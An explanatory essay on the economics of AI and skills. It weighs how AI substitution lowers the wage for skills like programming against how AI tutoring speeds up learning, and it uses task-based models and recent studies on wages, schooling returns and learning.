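# How AI can lower the pay for a skill while making the skill easier to learn

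## Two effects of AI on the value of learning a skill

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects the value of learning a skill in two ways. It can do work that people with the skill used to be paid to do, and it can teach the skill. In programming it does both. For example, a 30-year-old bookkeeper might be deciding in late 2026 whether to spend a year of evenings learning to program. An AI tutor can explain her error messages at midnight and pick her next exercise, but the firms that might hire her at the end of the year already use AI to write programs.

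Unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering is discouraging, at about 7.1 per cent, according to the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). The article attributes part of this to the many students who enrolled during the coding boom, so AI does not explain all of it. The evidence on teaching is more encouraging. In *StudentBench* (2026), students learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. Students for whom the system chose each next problem beat students with a fixed sequence by 0.15 standard deviations on a final exam without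 AI, roughly the difference between the 50th and 56th percentiles. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the study measured the benefit of better-designed AI teaching, not the benefit of using AI over not using it.

### The return to an hour of study

Economists call the knowledge and abilities that make a person productive human capital. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) recounts how Theodore Schultz framed education as an investment in human capital in 1960, and how Gary Becker, Jacob Mincer and Yoram Ben-Porath developed formal theories of the idea over the following years. Learning is an investment in the same sense as buying a machine, because the learner gives up time now for returns later. Those returns are large, and Deming (2022), in *Four Facts about Human Capital*, attributes at least a third of the variation in labour earnings within countries to human capital.

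The earnings from another hour of study depend on the skill wage and the amount of skill gained in that hour. The skill wage, *w*, is what the labour market pays for one unit of the skill. In the standard model of a competitive market, it equals what one more unit of the skill adds to a firm's output. The skill gained per hour falls as study goes on. For example, a student usually learns less in the two-hundredth hour of a programming course than in the tenth. The gain also depends on learning productivity, *a*, a multiplier on how much skill a given amount of study produces.

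Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, isolated learning productivity by giving 211 undergraduates the same 35-minute limit to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI, and everyone then took a test without it. The students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. Both groups spent the same time learning on average, so the difference reflects more learning per minute.

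Multiplying the two quantities gives the return to learning time:

**return to learning time = skill wage × skill gained from one more hour**

If *t* hours of study without AI produce *f(t)* units of skill, and AI multiplies that by *a*, the return on one more hour of study is *w* × *a* × *f′(t)*, where *w* is the pay per unit of skill and *f′(t)* is the skill that hour would add without AI.

Suppose the bookkeeper measures her programming skill in points, each point adds $200 to her yearly salary, and an hour of study earns her a tenth of a point. The hour is then worth $20 a year. An AI tutor that helps her learn 50% faster raises this to $30. If AI in the workplace also cuts the value of a point to $150, the hour is worth $22.50, still more than before AI. If it cuts the value to $100, the hour is worth $15, less than before AI even though she learns faster. To decide whether to study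 at all, she would add up the yearly gains over the years she expects to use the skill and compare the total with what an hour of her evening is worth to her.

A person deciding whether to learn a skill can try an AI tutor now and see how fast she learns. But she can't yet see what employers will pay for the skill after she finishes, which is the wage that matters for her decision.

### Substitutes, complements and elasticity

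AI pushes the wage for a skill down if it replaces the skill and up if it makes the skill more useful. In a bakery whose only oven is always full, a third baker might add just ten loaves a day. If the owner buys a second oven, that baker might add forty. Ovens and bakers are complements, because more of one makes an extra unit of the other worth more. If the owner then buys a kneading machine, a worker who only kneads by hand might go from adding sixty loaves a day to adding five. The machine and the hand-kneader are substitutes, because more of one makes an extra unit of the other worth less.

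The same AI tool can substitute for some workers and complement others. For example, a coding assistant may substitute for a programmer who writes routine functions on request, and complement a colleague who decides what the software should do and notices when it behaves differently.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If a café raises its coffee price by 10 per cent and sells 5 per cent fewer cups, the elasticity of sales with respect to price is −0.5. If firms' stock of AI grows by 10 per cent and the skill wage for routine programming falls by 2 per cent, the elasticity of that wage with respect to AI is −0.2. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily buyers swap one thing for another. If butter becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to margarine and households raise their ratio of margarine to butter by 3 per cent in response,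 that elasticity is 3.

Workers can become more productive without being paid more. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises output per worker whatever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, but it raises the wage only if the two are complements.

AI changes both factors in the product. Through *workplace substitution*, AI does work that people were paid to do with a skill, which lowers the skill wage. Through *educational complementarity*, AI raises the amount of skill that one more hour of study produces. *Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) treats the two effects as a single problem, with programming as its example, and observes that economists had "typically analyzed" them "in isolation". Labour economists mostly asked how AI affects the demand for skills and took the supply as given, while economists of education measured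 how well AI teaches. Peterson's model includes a condition for which effect is larger, and he argues from it that schools will drift towards teaching the skills that are losing value.

### Performing with AI and having learned

In the formula, skill means what the bookkeeper can do without AI. The work she does with an AI system's help is a poor measure of that skill.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants in total. When students who learned with AI could also use it in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than students taught without it, a large effect. When the exam barred AI, they scored 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only three of the studies allowed AI in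 the exam, so the exact size of the larger effect is unreliable. The gap between the two kinds of exam is more credible, because no other feature of the studies that Maier and colleagues examined explained the variation in results.

Professionals show the same split. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, Tamkin's employer, reported average scores of 50 per cent for the assisted group and 67 per cent for the others. The two groups took nearly the same time to finish the tasks, about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without. A manager who saw only the finished code and the completion times would have had no reason to suspect that the assisted group understood the library much less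 well. The assistant was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but it could already write complete and correct solutions to both tasks, so a newer model would have been little better at that.

Using AI does not necessarily prevent learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students with access to AI were still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations a week later, on a test that nobody could use AI for. The exceptions were the students who had AI write for them. They handed in better essays on the first day but had lost the advantage a week later, when they wrote unaided. They were only 9 per cent of the AI users, a handful of people, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It is consistent with the trial with the developers, where those who handed over all the coding gained some speed but learned less about the library.

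Learners have trouble telling whether AI help has improved their own skill. In a game experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played with AI help showed no reliable advantage once it was gone, yet they rated their success in the unaided rounds higher than the control group did. Scores with and without help were negatively correlated, at −0.31 across 97 participants. Aided scores were therefore a poor predictor of unaided ones, though the correlation doesn't show that the help did harm, since weaker players may have relied on it more. Similarly, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that predictions based on people's AI-assisted results on logic puzzles overestimated how well they would do alone.

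The bookkeeper will have AI at work, so she might fairly ask whether her ability to work without it matters outside an exam. That depends on what employers pay extra for.

### The level of a wage and the extra pay for skill

AI can raise wages while reducing how much more people earn for having more skill. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) presents a model in which this can happen. The model separates codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from practice-based knowledge, the judgment that comes from doing the work. AI supplies codified knowledge, which the model adds to the worker's own. If the worker brings *E* units and the machine *M*, then *E* + *M* units are available for the job.

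As a simplified numerical example, suppose two workers have equal practice-based knowledge, and hourly pay is a dollar rate times the square root of the codified knowledge available, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. One worker knows 16 units and the other knows 25. AI then makes 24 units available to each of them.

| Situation | Worker with 16 units | Worker with 25 units | Extra pay for 9 more units |
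|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, rate of $5 | $20.00 | $25.00 | $5.00 (25%) |
| AI adds 24 units, rate of $5 | $31.62 | $35.00 | $3.38 (11%) |
| AI adds 24 units, rate of $2.50 | $15.81 | $17.50 | $1.69 (11%) |

In the second row, both workers earn more than they did before AI, and the less skilled one gains more. But the nine extra units now add $3.38 an hour to pay, down from $5, so the skill wage has fallen by about a third. An AI tutor would have to raise the skill gained per hour of study by nearly half to keep study as rewarding as it was.

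The last row allows for a fall in what customers pay for the output, perhaps because every firm can now produce it cheaply. Both workers end up poorer than they started. The percentage premium for skill is the same as in the row above, so a rise or fall in an occupation's wages does not show how the pay for skill within it has changed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not predict the level of wages either. They predict that pay will rise less steeply with skill, because a worker's own knowledge becomes a smaller share of the knowledge used on the job. For the worker with 16 units, 1 per cent more knowledge of her own raised pay by 0.5 per cent when it was all the knowledge on the job, but raises it by only 0.2 per cent once her 16 units are part of a pool of 40. They prove that this premium falls regardless of how easily codified and practice-based knowledge replace each other.

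The proof assumes that a unit of knowledge from the machine does the same job as a unit from the worker, which a sceptic could reject. If AI instead made each unit of a worker's own knowledge four times as useful, the two workers would earn $40 and $50 at the $5 rate. The premium would stay at 25 percent, and the extra pay for the same nine units would double to $10. Much of the disagreement about whether to learn to program is about which of these assumptions fits the kind of programming in question.

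Working well with AI can also be a paid skill, but it is a different skill from programming and has its own wage. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a computer science graduate who sent out hundreds of applications without success. An engineering firm then hired him to promote AI inside the company because he had done a group project with an AI-powered search tool.

In the pooled example, differences in pay for programming come from what workers can do without AI, because everyone in the office has the machine's 24 units. If the bookkeeper lets AI do her exercises for a year, she may finish with a folder of working programs but no programming ability of her own to add to the 24 units her employer could have given anyone.

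## How task-based models explain a skill losing its value

Workers earn less for a skill when employers need it for fewer tasks. Economists work out how much less using task-based models, in which output comes from many tasks and each task goes to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) gives the example of a smartphone, which takes design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, marketing and back-office work.

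Earlier models mostly assumed that new technology makes workers or machines better at what they already do. In those models, better machines raise everyone's wages, which makes it hard to explain why the pay of less educated Americans stagnated or fell over several decades. In a task-based model, a machine can also take over a task that people were paid to do. Those workers then have less work to share, and their wage can fall even while the economy grows.

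### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe two opposing effects of automation. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for workers in the remaining tasks as automation makes output cheaper and the economy produces more. Technology can also create new tasks. If people do these better than machines, demand for labour rises, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

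Suppose an economy's output needs 100 tasks. Workers with skill A, say programming, do 25 of them, workers with skill B, say nursing, do 50, and machines do the other 25. Workers can do only the tasks within their own skill, and they are equally good at all of those. An hour of machine time accomplishes as much as an hour of labour, so firms only have to compare their costs. Spending divides equally among the 100 tasks, however cheap any of them becomes, which economists call Cobb-Douglas production. Programmers do 25 per cent of the tasks, so they earn 25 per cent of all income.

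Now a machine becomes able to do one of the programmers' tasks at a lower cost. The programmers have 24 tasks left, so their share of income falls from 25 to 24 per cent. If total income stayed the same, this displacement effect would cut each programmer's pay by 4 per cent.

But total income grows, because the automated task is cheaper. If the machine costs half as much as a programmer, the same spending buys twice as much of the task. The task is 1 per cent of production, so doubling it multiplies output by 2 to the power 0.01, a rise of about 0.7 per cent. This productivity effect raises the wages of both programmers and nurses. Programmers still end up with about 3.3 per cent less than before, while nurses end up with 0.7 per cent more.

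To generalise, let *s* be skill A's share of all tasks, *d* the small share of all tasks that moves from A to machines, and *R* the ratio of A's wage to the machine's cost for the same work. Displacement lowers A's wage by *d*/*s*, and the productivity effect raises it by *d* × ln *R*, where ln is the natural logarithm. So:

**change in A's wage = d × (ln R − 1/s)**

**change in B's wage = d × ln R**

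A's wage rises only if ln *R* is greater than 1/*s*. For the programmers, *s* is 0.25, so ln *R* must exceed 4, which means they must cost about 55 times as much as the machine. B's wage rises whenever automation saves any money.

The condition is harder to meet for a narrower skill. If programmers did only 10 of the 100 tasks, the machine would have to be about 22,000 times cheaper for them to gain from losing one task. The economy would save the same amount as before, but programmers would lose a tenth of their work instead of a twenty-fifth.

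### When firms can get more machines

These formulas assume a fixed stock of machines, so the machine time for the new task has to come from other uses. Acemoglu and colleagues assume instead that firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant cost. Workers do better with this assumption because the return on machines still only covers their cost, so under competition the whole saving goes to labour.

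In the example, programmers receive a quarter of income and nurses half. When one task in 100 moves, the saving is ln *R* per cent of output, so a quarter of the programmers' percentage wage gain plus half of the nurses' must equal ln *R*. The programmers' wage still falls by 4 per cent relative to the nurses', because spending on programmers' tasks has shrunk by that much. Programmers therefore gain if ln *R* exceeds 2, which is the nurses' share of tasks divided by the programmers'. For that, the machine needs to be only about 7.4 times cheaper.

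| How many times cheaper the machine is | Programmers' wage, fixed stock of machines | Nurses' wage, fixed stock of machines | Programmers' wage, more machines at constant cost | Nurses' wage, more machines at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −3.9% | +0.1% | −2.5% | +1.5% |
| 2 | −3.3% | +0.7% | −1.7% | +2.3% |
| 10 | −1.7% | +2.3% | +0.4% | +4.4% |
| 55 | 0.0% | +4.0% | +2.7% | +6.7% |

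The capital stock is better treated as fixed over a few months and as growing over a decade or more. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, likewise find that the productivity effect dominates in the long run, because the amount of capital adjusts until the interest rate returns to its original level. In the example, the productivity effect dominates for the average wage. Programmers' pay can still fall permanently if the machine is only a little cheaper than they are, and it falls relative to nurses' pay whatever the machine costs.

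### Why a small saving does the most harm

A displaced skill loses the most value when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Suppose a payroll clerk costs $30 an hour and software can do one of her tasks for $29 an hour. Her employer buys the software and saves a dollar an hour. If the software cost $3 an hour, the clerk would lose the same task, but the $27 saving would lower prices and raise demand for everything else, including the work she still does. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that is barely cheaper than the worker "so-so" automation.

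In the Cobb-Douglas example, displaced workers directly lose 1/ln *R* dollars for each dollar of extra output, before they receive any share of the gain. That loss is about $9.50 when the machine is 10 per cent cheaper than the worker, and about 43 cents when it costs a tenth as much.

Once a machine has taken over a task, further falls in its cost help the workers it displaced, because they have no more of that task to lose and the extra output raises demand for the tasks they kept. The worst time for a programmer is therefore when AI first becomes good enough and cheap enough to do part of the job. But as AI gets cheaper, it also becomes worth using for more tasks, so her wage may fall several times before it has time to recover.

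Technology that makes workers better at their own tasks has a much milder effect. If a tool let programmers do 10 per cent more in an hour, output in the example would rise by about 2.5 per cent. The price of their work would fall by roughly as much as its quantity rose, so their share of income would stay at 25 per cent. Pay would rise by about 2.5 per cent for both programmers and nurses. Where tasks are harder to substitute for each other than in the Cobb-Douglas case, the price falls by more than the quantity rises, and programmers gain less than nurses.

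New tasks help a skill more directly. If technology creates a 101st task and programmers do it, their share of income rises from 25 to 25.7 per cent, a gain of 3 per cent before any growth in output. The nurses' share shrinks by about 1 per cent, so they gain only if the new task raises output by more than that. Programming grew in this way, and Acemoglu and colleagues list the design and programming of new devices among the occupations that gained many new tasks over the past six decades. The Hamilton Project, a policy group at the Brookings Institution, sorts technological change into five kinds and finds that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers.

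### Ripples, and evidence from 1980 to 2016

The nurses in the example are safe partly because no programmer can become one. In reality, displaced workers look for other work and push down wages in the jobs they move into. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects. A bookkeeper choosing what to learn should therefore consider which other workers could move into the same job, as well as whether AI can do it. Displaced programmers, for example, may be able to learn a skill similar enough to programming within months.

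Acemoglu and colleagues tested the task model on US data from 1980 to 2016, dividing workers into 500 groups by traits such as age, gender and race. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per adult fell by 8.2 per cent. The Cobb-Douglas example would predict a similar fall in relative wages, of 10 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67 to 84 per cent of the change in wage differences between the groups.

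These are comparisons between groups, so they leave out any productivity gain that raised everyone's pay. A group whose wages fell 12 per cent relative to others might still have earned more than before. The technologies were industrial robots and conventional software, and generative AI may affect a different set of tasks. The data still support the mechanism, because losing tasks went together with losing relative pay on a large scale and over a long period.

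### Which tasks the machine takes

Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks, such as recording transactions, and of inventory clerks, such as compiling stock lists. The bookkeeper from the previous section is an accounting clerk. In the task model, two occupations that lose similar tasks should fare similarly, but these two did not. Autor and Thompson report in *Expertise* what happened to each, adjusting pay for inflation and averaging it in logarithms, which gives less weight to very high earners.

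| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeepers became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people to do. A bookkeeper who no longer adds up columns spends more of the day finding out why the accounts don't balance, which takes training. An inventory clerk whose computer does the record-keeping is left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves, which most adults can learn quickly.

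Their model adds two assumptions to the task model. The first is that an expert can do everything a less expert worker can do, but not the reverse. The second is that a worker has to do every task in her job that a machine doesn't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can hold the job. If a machine takes over that task, more people can do the job, so employment rises and the wage falls. If the machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining workers spend their time on work that fewer people can do, so the wage rises and employment falls.

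In programming, an AI system that writes the boilerplate but leaves the difficult debugging to people would raise the pay of good debuggers. If it instead did the debugging and left people to type requests and click through the results, almost anyone could do the job, and programmers' pay would drop towards the pay for other work that almost anyone can do.

Automation can first raise a worker's wage and then lower it. In the model, automation takes over easier tasks before harder ones. Until it reaches the hardest task in her job, it makes her more productive and tends to raise her wage. Once it can do that task, people without her expertise can do her job, and her wage falls to the level of jobs that need no expertise. Several good years for experts who use AI are therefore weak evidence that their skill will keep its value. The model is a poor guide to exact timing, though, because real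 AI systems don't necessarily learn the tasks people find easy before the ones people find hard.

### Measuring expertise

To test these predictions, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise each task requires from the words in official job descriptions. They counted a word as more expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and appears mostly in one field, such as plumbing or ornithology. They took the word frequencies from a word guide for teachers. The method is crude, since a job description may use an obscure word for a simple task. But occupations whose descriptions scored higher also paid more, so the measure captures something that employers pay for.

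They then compared the task descriptions for each occupation in 1977 with those in 2018. The wording had changed almost everywhere, so they used a language-processing technique to match tasks by meaning, and counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018. They linked these changes to pay and employment in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018.

Wages moved as the model predicts. An occupation's relative pay fell if it lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and rose if it lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction. Separately, occupations that gained tasks expanded and those that lost tasks shrank.

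Tasks could have disappeared for reasons other than automation, such as trade or a reorganisation of work. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had vanished. This prediction uses nothing that happened after 1977. Occupations predicted to lose expertise did lose it, and their relative pay fell, while pay rose in those predicted to gain it. This result makes computers a more credible cause, although occupations with different routine tasks may also have differed in other ways.

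Autor and Thompson acknowledge another reading of the employment evidence. The number of bookkeepers may have fallen because computers made each one so productive that firms needed fewer, not because too few people were qualified. The difference matters a lot to somebody deciding whether to become a bookkeeper, because training would have got her a job at the higher wage if qualified people were scarce, but she might have trained and found no opening if firms needed fewer bookkeepers.

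Their results also seem to conflict with those of Acemoglu and colleagues on one point. On average, pay did not fall in occupations that lost tasks, but it did fall for groups of people who lost tasks. Both findings can be true. If a clerk loses her job and finds worse-paid work in a shop, her loss counts in the figures for people like her but not in the average pay of clerks, which covers those who stayed.

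### When AI makes a task easier for people

A machine can also lower the skill that a task requires without taking the task over. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification. They distinguish it from augmentation, in which AI makes all workers faster at a task, and from automation, in which AI does the task instead of them. For example, an AI system automates contract drafting if it writes the contract for a lawyer to sign, but simplifies drafting if it explains each clause well enough for a paralegal to write the contract.

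Simplification narrows the productivity gap between workers who meet a task's skill requirement and those who fall short. Althoff and Reichardt rate skills and task requirements on a scale from 1 to 7. They estimate that a worker one point short of a requirement is 4.3 per cent less productive at that task than if she met it. The loss grows with the square of the shortfall, so a worker two points short is about 16 per cent less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was two points short becomes about 14 per cent more productive, while a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing. The employer then has less reason to pay extra for the better-qualified worker.

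One task-based model simulates a labour market in which people choose occupations and gain skill by doing demanding tasks. Its estimates of how skills affect pay come from an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. Its estimates of what AI can do come from language models, which were asked to rate nearly 20,000 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of the time that tasks take, and 22 per cent of tasks could be automated. When a task's skill requirement changes, it most often falls by one point.

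In the simulation's moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 per cent in the long run. The 90-10 wage ratio, the pay of someone near the top of the distribution divided by that of someone near the bottom, falls by 24 per cent, so a ratio of 4 would become about 3. The ratio falls by 13 per cent with slow progress and 33 per cent with rapid progress.

Most of the rise in average pay comes from augmentation, which adds 22 per cent, and automation, which adds 8. Simplification subtracts about 3, because people who do easier tasks build up less skill on the job. But simplification causes nearly all of the fall in inequality. When Althoff and Reichardt removed it from their model, inequality rose slightly.

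In the simulation, AI reduces the benefit of entering the labour market with more skill for all five kinds of skill. The benefit falls most for verbal skill and least for manual and mathematical skill. One more point of verbal skill reduces a person's gain from AI by the equivalent of a permanent 0.8 per cent pay cut. The average gain for new workers is much larger, worth a 37 per cent pay rise, so a person with strong verbal skills in this simulation is still much better off with AI than without it, but benefits less from having developed those skills. Among university subjects, engineering and architecture become more valuable relative to others, while law and philosophy become less valuable.

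The results by occupation are less encouraging for the bookkeeper. Total pay shrinks in office and administrative work, which includes her present job. Computer and mathematical occupations, which she hopes to join, rank fourth from the bottom of 22 groups. Total pay depends on the number of jobs as well as the wage, so the ranking does not predict what any one programmer will earn.

### How much depends on adoption

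The 28 per cent rise comes from a version of the model in which everyone uses AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt also ran a version in which using AI takes training and reorganisation. To match how many people in different education groups used AI at work in 2024, they had to set this cost at 28 per cent of a worker's output for the slowest learners and 22 per cent for the fastest. With this cost included, the average wage rises by only 0.3 per cent, but the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15 per cent.

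The reward for skill therefore falls somewhat in both versions, and only the version without adoption costs has a large general pay rise to offset this. Adoption costs estimated from 2024 data are probably too high for later years, since people learn to use new tools and the tools become easier to use. Althoff and Reichardt treat the lower figure as conservative.

The simulation leaves out unemployment and new tasks. A worker who switches occupation faces a penalty but never spends a year looking for a job, so the transition looks easier than it would be. Leaving out new tasks makes the results too pessimistic, because new tasks were a large source of rising pay in the data from 1980 to 2016. The ratings of AI's abilities are also a weakness, because they come from models such as GPT-4o that are far behind those of late 2026, although the ratings agree fairly well with human ratings and with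 experiments.

Job advertisements show one part of the mechanism. Althoff and Reichardt tracked the expertise that employers asked for in a sample of US postings, using a word-based measure like Autor and Thompson's. Before 2022, the occupations they expected AI to simplify showed no unusual trend. Required expertise in those occupations then fell relative to others, and by early 2026 the drop was 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected simplification. Employers might have changed their advertisements for other reasons, and less demanding advertisements do not prove that pay or hiring has changed.

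Radiology is a warning against relying too heavily on a forecast about a single skill. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton urged the field to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to replace them within five years. By 2024 about two-thirds of US radiology departments used AI, yet the number of employed radiologists had grown by 23 per cent since 2016, compared with about 10 per cent for all workers. Their wages grew by 30 per cent, somewhat less than the average of 37 per cent. Althoff and Reichardt think simplification would produce this combination of fast job growth and slower wage growth, but an ageing population that needs more scans could also explain much of the job growth.

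### Tools that help without automating

AI can change wages a great deal even if it takes over no tasks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, built two models without automation, on the grounds that people mostly use current AI as a tool. In one, using AI takes its own expertise, and progress in AI widens the set of tasks where that expertise is useful. Having more people with this expertise increases the productivity gain and weakens the rise in inequality that AI would otherwise cause. Althoff and Reichardt find that AI narrows inequality, so the direction depends on who can use the tools. AI mainly helps people who lack other skills if anyone can use it, but if using it well takes rare expertise, the people with that expertise gain most.

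The other model is about which tasks workers can do with their existing skills. AI tools widen that range, and workers move towards the best-paid tasks. Output depends heavily on the tasks with too few workers, because shortages there delay all the other work. Wage inequality depends more on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A new tool can therefore raise productivity and either raise or lower inequality.

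A software company might have twenty people who write code and only one who can check it for security flaws, so finished code piles up waiting to be checked. If an AI tool enables five of the coders to check code as well, the company can release far more software. The original checker loses some of the extra pay that came from being the only one, and the remaining coders have less competition. If the tool instead enables the sales staff to write code, the backlog grows and the company gains little. The checker can ask for a raise, while the coders have to compete with their colleagues from sales. AI hasn't taken over a task in either case, but in the second, writing code has lost value simply because more people can do it.

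## What pay and hiring show so far

AI can make a skill less rewarding without changing average pay, because employers can hire fewer people or offer a smaller pay premium for greater knowledge. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, average base pay in the American occupations most exposed to AI has followed a similar path to pay in other occupations. But fewer young people now work in the most exposed occupations, and a year of schooling raises pay there slightly less than it used to. It is harder to show that AI caused either change.

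### The pay for a year of schooling

In a model by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, AI adds to workers' own codified knowledge. They tested the model on about 656,000 records of hourly pay from a monthly survey of American households, covering 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations with an index that predates ChatGPT and scores how far the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can do. They compared the top quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

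They estimated how much more a worker earned than someone in the same occupation with one year less schooling. They then checked whether that difference changed more in the exposed occupations than in other occupations after ChatGPT came out.

They report the answer in log points. If the natural logarithms of two wages differ by 0.075, the wages are 7.5 log points apart, or about 7.8 per cent. Log points and percentages are nearly equal for small differences, but log points can be added together. Four years of schooling at 7.5 log points each make 30 log points, or about 35 per cent.

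Before ChatGPT, a year of schooling added about 7.5 log points to pay in occupations exposed to AI and 1.7 in the comparison group. Afterwards, the figure fell to about 6.9 in exposed occupations and stayed at 1.7 in the comparison group. The full estimate, which compares the changes in the two groups, is a fall of 0.55 log points, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.9. The extra pay for four more years of schooling in an exposed occupation therefore fell from about 35 per cent to 32 per cent.

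That is a loss of about 7 per cent of the original return. If pay for a particular skill fell by the same proportion, an AI tutor would have to raise the skill gained per hour by only about 8 per cent to make up for it.

### The pay for experience

The model also predicts how AI changes the pay for experience. Workers gain practice-based knowledge fastest in their first few years. If this knowledge and codified knowledge are complements, cheap codified knowledge from AI makes judgment more valuable, and those early years add more to pay. But experience also includes routines for older technology, which AI can make obsolete. So:

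**return to a year of experience = practice's share of output × that year's percentage growth in practice-based knowledge − the lost value of routines learned that year**

A developer's third year of programming might teach her to notice when a client's request will break something else, while her twenty-fifth might mostly deepen her knowledge of an old system that AI can now read and rewrite. The gain from early experience depends on knowledge from practice and knowledge from AI being complements. With Cobb-Douglas production, practice would keep the same share of output however much knowledge AI supplied.

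The survey results fit this pattern. In exposed occupations, the return to one more year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers with three years of experience, hardly changed for those with fifteen, and fell by 0.12 log points for those with twenty-five. The change turns negative at about 18 years in the main estimate, and somewhat later with more flexible curves.

These numbers describe how steeply pay rises over a career. Adding up the yearly changes along the fitted curve gives a rise of nearly 3 per cent in the pay of a worker with 18 years of experience, relative to that of a complete beginner with the same schooling.

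Experience here means age minus years of schooling minus six, so a 30-year-old bookkeeper who left school at 18 would count as having 12 years of experience on her first day as a programmer. The survey data therefore can't show how employers treat people who change occupations.

For a worker with sixteen years of schooling and fifteen of experience, pay in an exposed occupation ended up about 3 per cent lower than if it had followed the comparison group. The gap was considerably smaller for workers with less schooling.

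### How well the result holds up

Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to a date when the supposed cause was absent. They used data from 2018 to 2021 and treated January 2020, just before the pandemic, as the date of the shock. The return to schooling changed by only 0.02 log points, so the method does not produce a fall whenever office work is disrupted. The returns to schooling in exposed and comparison occupations had also moved together in the years before ChatGPT.

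Another check, which compared the least exposed quarter of occupations with the next quarter up, raises more doubt. It showed a similar fall in the return to schooling, although AI should have had little effect on either group. Unlike the gap in the main comparison, this one was already narrowing before ChatGPT, and the return to experience did not change in the same way. Still, something other than AI was reducing the return to schooling in part of the labour market.

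The timing is also odd, because a technology that spread through workplaces over several years should have had a growing effect. The return to schooling fell by 0.91 log points in the first twelve months after ChatGPT's release, more than the average for the whole period.

The most serious measurement problem concerns high earners. The survey used to record weekly pay only up to $2,884.61, or about $150,000 a year. In April 2023 the Census Bureau began replacing the pay of people above the limit with an average for top earners. The change came five months after ChatGPT's release and mostly affected exposed occupations, where 11.5 per cent of records were above the limit, compared with 0.7 per cent in the comparison group.

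Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat each of these wages as a lower bound and estimate the rest by assuming that the logarithm of pay follows a bell curve. If they instead use the Census Bureau's averages as actual pay, the fall in the return to schooling shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09 log points. But doing so gives every top earner in a given month the same pay, which hides any reward for schooling among them. A fairer test, which applies the old limit to every year, gives a fall of 0.53. The treatment of top earners may help explain why a 2026 paper by Absawy, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues discuss, found a rising education premium in data from the same survey.

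The schooling result holds under most other changes to the analysis. It is 0.49 log points without computer and mathematical occupations, and 0.42 with a different index of exposure. The early-career gain from experience is less certain because it is much weaker with that other index. A small fall in the pay for schooling is credible, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker.

### What schooling says about a single skill

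Years of schooling are a rough measure of any one skill, because a year of engineering counts the same as a year of literature. Employers may also pay for a degree partly because it helps them pick out capable applicants. If AI gives them another way to judge applicants, the pay for a degree can fall even if the knowledge behind it remains just as useful.

The 7 per cent fall is an average over everything schooling provides. If it came entirely from skills that account for a quarter of the return, those skills would have lost about 29 per cent of their value and the others nothing. Programming could be in either group.

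### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

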